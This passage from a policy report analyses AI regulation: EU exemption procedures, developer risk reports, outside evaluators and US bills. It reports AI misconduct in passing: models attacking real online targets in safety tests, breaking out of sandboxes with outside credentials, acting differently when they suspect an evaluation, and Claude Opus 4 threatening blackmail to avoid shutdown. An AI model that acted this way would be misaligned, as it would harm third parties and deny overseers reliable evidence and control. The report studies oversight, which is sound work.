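Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's bills, and Llama 3.1 405B exceeded it almost fourfold. The provider can contest the presumption under a procedure set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*:

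1. **Notification.** The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Notice may be due before training ends, since, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, developers allocate computing power well in advance.
2. **Arguments.** With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
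3. **Decision.** The Commission must reject arguments that are not well enough supported. It gives reasons whether it accepts or rejects them, and the provider can respond to a draft rejection. The provider's duties continue in the meantime.
4. **After acceptance.** The systemic-risk duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission can reverse its decision, for example if it relied on misleading information.
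5. **Designation.** The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists under the European Commission's *Article 90*.
6. **Reassessment.** After six months, the provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider, if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

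The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. In its view, a model that is safe only because of its filters still poses systemic risk, although the provider can use the filters to meet its duty to reduce that risk. OpenAI's 2022 argument, which relied on its control over customers, would therefore fail, as would an argument based on Meta's rating of Muse Spark as "moderate or lower" after safeguards.

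A provider has a better chance of showing that its model is well behind the leaders. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time, which makes it another moving baseline. A model released in 2027 could be more capable than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under its stricter safeguards in 2025, and still be far enough behind the leaders to qualify for an exemption. The Commission could still designate such a model on its own initiative, using broader criteria that include how widely people use it.

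The evidence is also weaker when a provider notifies the Commission before training ends. With no finished model to test, the provider may have to rely on forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. Article 52 gives a right to reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission has designated, not to those that submitted forecasts and failed to persuade it.

### The Code's rule for similar models

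In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that providers can sign as a way of complying with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which independent experts drafted. Signatories assess each model before release and send the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

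Some duties are lighter for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
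- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on quick benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the developer must know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

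A model that qualifies brings its developer four concessions:

- The developer does not have to arrange independent outside tests for that risk.
- After release, it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report.
- If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer does not have to update the report every six months.

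All four reduce outside scrutiny, while the developer's duties to run its own tests, maintain safeguards and report incidents largely remain. Reducing outside scrutiny is reasonable if outsiders have already examined a stronger model from the same family. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gave the example of a company that trains Claude's three sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little extra to do for those two.

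The case is weaker when the reference model was released before July 2025. Such a model can qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as there is no good reason to think it unsafe. Its developer may have tested it thoroughly or hardly at all.

The developer decides whether a new model qualifies. It must justify the decision in its Model Report, but it doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report doesn't have to include the justification for treating the model as similar, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before an official sees that justification.

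Two other exemptions in the Code depend on the developer's own account. A developer can skip outside tests if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It can also skip the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The second exemption is a sound use of marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download.

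The lighter rules apply only to companies that have signed the Code. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies that don't sign must tell the European Commission how they intend to comply by other means.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code plans to train a model, M, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer's current flagship, F, has been through the full assessment.

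The developer settles M's computing budget on 1 March, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March. It decides to contest the presumption. M hasn't been trained yet, so the developer uses smaller training runs to forecast that M will score 60% on a general benchmark where the leading models score 80%. The forecast helps its case, as does M exceeding the threshold only twofold. If the Commission accepts the argument, all of M's systemic-risk duties end. If further training later brings M to 78%, the developer must notify the Commission again.

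Now suppose the Commission rejects the argument. The developer can still use the Code's rule for similar models, because that rule doesn't require M to be free of systemic risk. Once M is ready, the developer compares it with F:

| Benchmark | F | M |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70% | 60% |
| Biology | 52% | 50% |
| Hacking | 40% | 47% |

M does not qualify for the exemption from outside testing for cyber risk unless the developer can show that a seven-point gain makes no material difference. If it can't, the developer needs outside evaluators to test M's hacking abilities. M appears to qualify for the exemption for biological risk, so the developer could skip the outside tests there.

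But M's lower biology score may be due to chance. If the benchmark has 200 questions and the two scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from M being about 12 points worse to about 8 points better. With the same two-point gap, the developer would need about 770 questions to rule out M being more than three points better. Giving both models the same questions would probably reduce that number.

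The Code requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for this kind of uncertainty. If developers applied this requirement strictly, they would have to run something close to an equivalence test. But the Code doesn't specify the margin, so the developer chooses it and the AI Office has to notice if it is too small.

If evidence later shows that F is unsafe, F can no longer serve as the reference. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped for M.

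### Whether the regulator can check

The best argument for the Article 52 procedure is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a null result from a small trial should not be enough for an exemption. The developer must make its case in writing, and an official who doubts the case can reject it, giving reasons.

Exemptions could also improve the supervision of the most dangerous models. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs wrote in July 2025 that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and asked the Commission for a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption. Without one, officials might spend much of their time on models well behind the most advanced ones.

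The main objection is that the Commission may not have enough people to examine a developer's case properly. The developer knows its model far better than any official and chooses which benchmark results to present. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, along with higher pay and faster hiring for technical experts.

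A shortage of staff at the AI Office matters much more for the Code's rule than for Article 52. If officials don't review a developer's arguments under Article 52, the systemic-risk duties stay in force, so delay hurts the developer. Under the Code, the developer applies the lighter duties itself, and they stay in place unless an official objects, so an overworked office would tend to leave exemptions unchecked.

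Overworked officials might still accept weak arguments under Article 52, because rejecting one requires a draft decision, a hearing and perhaps a court case. The article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it has received or its replies to them, so outside researchers may be unable to check the evidence behind an exemption. Publishing the Commission's reasons would make it easier to detect when officials had accepted a weak argument.

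### Delays and enforcement in 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

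Legislators amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus but kept the Article 52 procedure. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the category OpenAI had wanted to keep GPT-3 out of, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. This was regulatory forbearance, but the Commission had proposed the delay mainly because technical standards were not ready, a reason that doesn't depend on any finding of low risk.

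The AI Office gained its new powers just after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In early October, the Commission nevertheless faced criticism over the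 pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). A week later, the Euronews headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the AI companies' incidents as the first test of the new powers.

These events put pressure on the Commission to examine developers more closely, but they reveal little about how it handles requests for exemption. The required public list can't show this either, since a large model might be missing because the Commission accepted the provider's arguments, because the provider never notified the Commission, or because the list was out of date.

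## Risk reports, outside evaluators and federal bills in 2026

The European Commission can now demand the evidence behind a developer's low-risk finding, but in the United States outsiders usually see that evidence only if the developer allows it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access to such evidence, which makes it possible to examine whether publishing a low-risk finding can bring a developer more scrutiny.

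### Anthropic's February report

Anthropic began with a pilot risk report in October 2025, which it published alongside an independent review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

The first full version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February. A system card covers one model, but this report covers the whole company, including its safeguards and the models it runs only internally. It gives a rating for each of four threats:

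| Threat | Main reasons for the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude inside an organisation that relies on it | No sign of consistent dangerous goals; internal monitoring | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and speeds up a technical field | Claude Opus 4.6 is "far from" automating the work fully | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users, security for the weights | Very low but not negligible |
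| New chemical or biological weapons | Opus 4.6 judged unable to help well-resourced teams | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic assesses each risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The second measure sensibly addresses the moving baseline, because a company can't make it look smaller by pointing to equally dangerous rivals.

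Anthropic then argued that these low risks were acceptable. It wrote that, with risks this low, its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do useful things. That is a judgement about Anthropic's own value to the world, which no test of Claude could confirm.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument. METR would probably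 have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic showed METR its planned changes to the text, and METR expected the public version to reflect them. So the assurance did lead to an outside check, which exposed mistakes that a reader of the published report could not have found but didn't change the rating.

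### What the August report disclosed

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. Most of the press led with Anthropic's decision to raise its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the main reason was a set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had removed the models' usual safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted on its own against real targets online, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating anyway.

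The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argued that the press had missed a more serious disclosure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. The setting that kept the classifiers off also stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

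When Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" in February, it listed the classifiers among its safeguards, but for this group they had been off for nine months without anyone noticing. The rating may still have been right, since Anthropic reasons that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. But one of the stated reasons for the rating was partly false, and METR's review could not have caught this because it covered only automated research. Anthropic found the gap itself and published it.

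On 10 August, the disclosures of 2026 also led Representative Greg Casar to demand information from Anthropic about security incidents. A follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) listed questions the company had "failed to fully answer", including whether it could now affirm that the three incidents it had found in 141,006 runs were the only ones. That is a good question about a reassuring number, but a letter from one member of Congress doesn't oblige a company to answer it.

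In November, Anthropic gave the same rating, "low", to the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in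 real use. Keeping the rating at "low" despite the better score therefore seems reasonable.

### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a company reaches it when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

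In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two in that version and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

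The public sentence was literally true, since the figure was 1.5% below the threshold, and Anthropic did think its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to the threshold, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

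METR published a broader assessment the same day. Most of its team thought that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence is less precise than that sounds:

- The main analysis gave a speed-up of about 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
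- A true rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, an estimate it called subjective. With so much uncertainty, nobody could have shown from benchmarks that the speed-up was less than twofold. Anthropic would have needed an upper limit below two to say so with confidence.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted the qualification about tasks and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

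Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and withholding such information has a safety benefit, but it also protects trade secrets. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

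For most people, then, the review replaced trust in Anthropic with trust in METR. That is still an improvement, because METR has no product to sell and its conclusion was less convenient for the company. The review may also have influenced what Anthropic disclosed. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say it had. The company cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not credit METR. It has another good reason to be candid, since investors can sue under securities law over a misleading prospectus.

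### Meta's reports and a wider exercise

Meta's two Muse Spark reports from 2026 rate each model with and without safeguards, so a reader can see how much a rating depends on them. Anthropic's overall ratings combine the model and its safeguards, which makes it harder to allow for a hidden failure of the safeguards. But each of Meta's ratings covers a single model, so it can go out of date with the next release, as the hacking rating did.

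Meta also took part in a wider outside assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, so that it could judge the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's later redactions concerned how fast it was improving its models, a subject much more useful to competitors. Companies may become less open with evaluators as the questions get closer to their commercial lead.

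### What the evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it should let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce published its terms in detail, so they can be compared with Anthropic's arrangement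 and with OpenAI's usual contracts from a year earlier, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) excerpts.

| | OpenAI's testers, 2025 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early versions of models; more where OpenAI thinks it necessary | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see |
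| Payment | Offered to all, declined by some | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs | None |
| Right to publish | Only with OpenAI's written approval | Transluce controls the report | Anthropic has no veto |
| Limits on content | No confidential information, including results from unreleased models | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |

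The METR terms come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). The report also says that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues on its risk team.

The largest practical difference concerns models that a company uses but hasn't released. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will examine at least one such model, but the agreement forbids publishing the results. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public would therefore learn nothing from Transluce about a dangerous internal model unless OpenAI released it. This matters more now that models help build their successors, since a company may use its strongest model for months before customers see it.

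OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part and decides on each request for further access. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how much that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right as essential to Apollo's pilot, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. These rights let evaluators show readers when a review was heavily restricted, although the missing evidence remains undisclosed.

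*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a period in which the company can fix what they find before anyone publishes it. Computer-security researchers do much the same, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before it is repaired. The delay is a drawback when the subject is the speed of AI progress. METR's comments on Anthropic's July models appeared in November, by which time Anthropic had newer models.

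Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who complained that the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it didn't meet the pledge but welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

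### Access that a company can end

The fact that nobody forced OpenAI is also what worries critics most. A month before the terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and in Gyges's view METR has too few staff for the job. Gyges also quoted METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

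The point about authority is right. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The point about independence is less persuasive. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and it publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and its wording in November. Neither criticism shows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should not release a profitable model. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, which gave it strong reasons both to want a reassuring review and to avoid being seen expelling the reviewers.

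A good review requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Redacted evidence makes tests especially hard for others to repeat.

Anthropic has another route to outside review that it can't wholly control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, may request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted in August that the Trust had not done so.

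Voluntary access has the advantage of speed. Amodei made his pledge in September, and METR's staff were at work in Anthropic's offices by mid-October, sooner than any legislature could have arranged. A company can also change the terms as soon as evaluators find they need something else, while a statute may fix them for years.

### The dispute over state laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. President Trump pursued a similar aim in December with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and made some broadband funding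 depend on a state's AI laws. The order could not repeal state laws, which only Congress or the courts can override.

The order's two main reasons are that American companies are in a race with foreign adversaries and that fifty sets of state rules would be hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, had made the same two arguments and named China as the rival. The order does not give any developer's low-risk finding as a reason, and neither argument depends on one, because fifty conflicting laws would be just as hard to comply with, and China would still be competing, even if chatbots gave attackers enormous help.

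Developers' test results showing dangers in their own models also served as arguments for regulation, as they had with SB 53. In a New York Times essay, *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook* (2025), Amodei opposed the moratorium and called for a federal transparency standard instead. He opened with an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a user's affair to avoid being shut down, then cited worrying results from OpenAI and Google.

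The complaint about conflicting laws is an argument for one national rule. It supports the moratorium poorly, because the moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them. The order at least asked officials to propose a national framework. The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on what a rule requires. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If approval for a release took that long, an American company could lose its lead in the market. A duty to publish test results would delay it by a few weeks at most, and it already does much of the testing.

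### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most capable models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes what they share. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. They differ in what they ask of developers:

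- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

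A low-risk finding would be most relevant to the MONITOR Act. Under the bill, the finding would become part of the developer's case for approval, and an official would decide whether the evidence was good enough. A developer could argue that waiting for approval would gain nothing because its tests already show its model to be safe. Anthropic's August report is an awkward precedent for letting the company judge its own evidence, since the private version was less confident than the public one about the most important threshold.

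The known arguments over federal rules mostly concern competition and compliance costs, so the best-documented federal decisions, the Senate's vote and the executive order, offer no clear example of a developer's assurance leading the government to refrain from regulating. Someone may still have used a low-risk finding against these three proposals, because companies and trade associations also make their case in letters and private meetings, and the debate on the bills has barely begun.

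The SAFE AI Act comes closest to answering Gyges. Under it, a company could not dismiss a government evaluator or redact a finding from a regulator who had already seen the evidence. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If Anthropic's models kept improving at the pace METR measured in October, they would gain as much on well-specified tasks in those 18 months as they used to in three years.

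## Whether voluntary assurances displace binding rules: experiments and other industries

Researchers cannot tell from the disputes in California, Brussels or Washington what officials would have done if developers had published nothing. Experiments come closer, because researchers can describe a company's voluntary effort to some people and not to others. Most of this research concerns environmental rules and studies companies' promises to restrain themselves. AI developers who report low risk are making a different claim, that there is little harm to prevent.

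### Experiments on voluntary environmental programmes

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments with voters, activists and government officials to test whether modest voluntary programmes weaken demand for stricter laws. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped them reach the activists. The study of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel of local government officials. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports that the research covered six environmental issues and describes it as a notable exception in a field that had mostly ignored voters' preferences.

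In all three groups, people who learned of a relatively modest voluntary programme were less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. That makes sense, because one advantage of a law is that it binds companies that would otherwise do nothing, which matters less if they have all volunteered.

The results for activists and officials are the most striking, because activists might be expected to notice when a programme offers much less than a law would, and officials have some power over whether a law passes. But the experiments measured what people said they wanted, and a legislator deciding on a real bill also hears from lobbyists, opponents and the press. A local official's answer about pollution is only indirect evidence of how a member of Congress would respond to a promise from an AI company.

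*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports a similar effect in Switzerland, where campaigners wanted to hold companies to account for their conduct in other countries. A narrow majority of Swiss voters nevertheless backed the stricter rules in a November 2020 referendum, but the proposal failed because it did not also win a majority of the cantons. Voluntary action can therefore reduce support for a rule and still leave a majority of voters in favour.

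If the results of the environmental experiments carry over to AI, promises from only some companies should weaken support for a law much less than promises from the whole industry. AI companies have not all made such commitments. Meta, for example, declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

Companies also don't always keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, including public reporting and research on risks to society. The best company scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%. The researchers credited only five of the 16 with reporting safety evaluations. If promises like these helped delay a law, the public may have received little in return.

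### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why a company might restrain itself before any law requires it. People who want a stricter law have to find one another, raise money and lobby, and they bear those costs even if they win. A company can act first and cut its pollution by just enough that a law is no longer worth the trouble. In simplified form, the public will not organise if

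B(law) − B(voluntary) ≤ K

Here B(law) is the public's benefit from the cuts a law would bring, B(voluntary) is its benefit from the cuts the company has already made, and K is the cost of organising.

Suppose a factory's neighbours value each tonne of pollution removed at $1 million. A law would remove 50 tonnes, and campaigning for it would cost them $20 million. If the factory does nothing, they campaign, because they would gain a net $30 million. If the factory voluntarily removes 30 tonnes, the law would remove only another 20, worth $20 million, which just covers the cost of the campaign. The neighbours then don't campaign, and the factory avoids removing those 20 tonnes.

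In this example, the neighbours are $30 million better off either way and the factory saves money, so economists don't assume that preempting a law is bad for society. But this result holds only if the neighbours know how much pollution the factory has removed and the factory keeps its emissions down after the threat of a law has passed. The cost of organising may also be an obstacle that a fairer political system would reduce.

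The model predicts that companies will do more when the public can organise more cheaply. The factory would have to remove 45 tonnes to prevent a campaign that cost only $5 million, but 10 tonnes would be enough to prevent one that cost $40 million. To test this, Maxwell and colleagues used data on releases of toxic chemicals, with membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases more where that threat had grown.

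This is good evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it does not show that their pollution cuts prevented one. Conservation groups may also have more members in places where customers and employees care about pollution, which would give companies another reason to clean up.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models self-regulation when activists can boycott a company, and finds that its effect depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, activists use boycotts to push the company into regulating itself, so the option of self-regulation helps them and hurts the company. With one, the company regulates itself to prevent public rules, and activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. The paper also finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays, which are more serious for a technology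 that changes within months than for one that changes over decades.

### When the company changes the estimate of risk

A low-risk finding can affect the same calculation without the company changing its conduct. Let *p* be the public's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, and *r* the share of the risk that a law would remove. People who respond only to expected losses will organise if

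*r* × *p* × L > K

Suppose the loss is $10 billion, the law would halve the risk, and organising to support the law costs $20 million. Organising is then worth the cost only if people think the probability of the loss without the law is above 0.4%. If they think it is 1%, the law is worth $50 million to them and they organise. If a developer's tests persuade them that it is 0.2%, the law is worth only $10 million and they don't.

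When a company keeps a promise, it reduces the actual danger, whereas a low-risk finding changes only what people believe about the danger. A correct finding spares the public a pointless campaign for regulation, but a wrong one leads people to give up a useful law without making them any safer. They may also take a long time to discover the mistake, because they would expect years without a catastrophe whether the risk was 1% or 0.2%. Pollution is easier to check, since anyone with the right equipment can measure it.

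A company that publishes test results can also make it easier to campaign for a law. Campaigners no longer have to run every test themselves, and they can argue from weaknesses in the company's tests, as the Center for AI Policy did with Meta's tests of Llama 3.1. A system card may therefore reduce pressure for a law by lowering the perceived risk, but add to that pressure by making organising easier. A warning, such as those California's working group cited in 2025, both raises the perceived risk and gives campaigners evidence.

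Many system cards contain both a finding about risk and a promise. When Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" after safeguards, it reported a level of risk and implicitly promised to keep the safeguards running. The environmental experiments are more relevant to the promise than to the rating.

### Reassuring messages about AI

The closest experiment on AI concerns its effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned a representative US sample of 2,142 people to five groups. Four groups each read a short text from a scientist or a journalist that was either positive or negative about AI's environmental impact, and the fifth read nothing. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

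The texts had a large effect on beliefs. Positive ones raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points, and negative ones lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged about 42 in the group that read nothing, changed much less. Negative texts raised it by 5.4 points, which was statistically significant. Positive texts lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not significant at the 5% level even in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.069).

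The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that positive messages led to "lower support for regulation". The figures for the positive texts imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1, so a modest fall is likely but not established. When the researchers analysed positive texts from journalists separately, they did find a significant fall of 6 points. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference to almost every other outcome.

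The study also does not show that warnings influence policy preferences more than reassurance does, because the difference between the two effects (5.4 and 4.2 points) is well within the margin of error.

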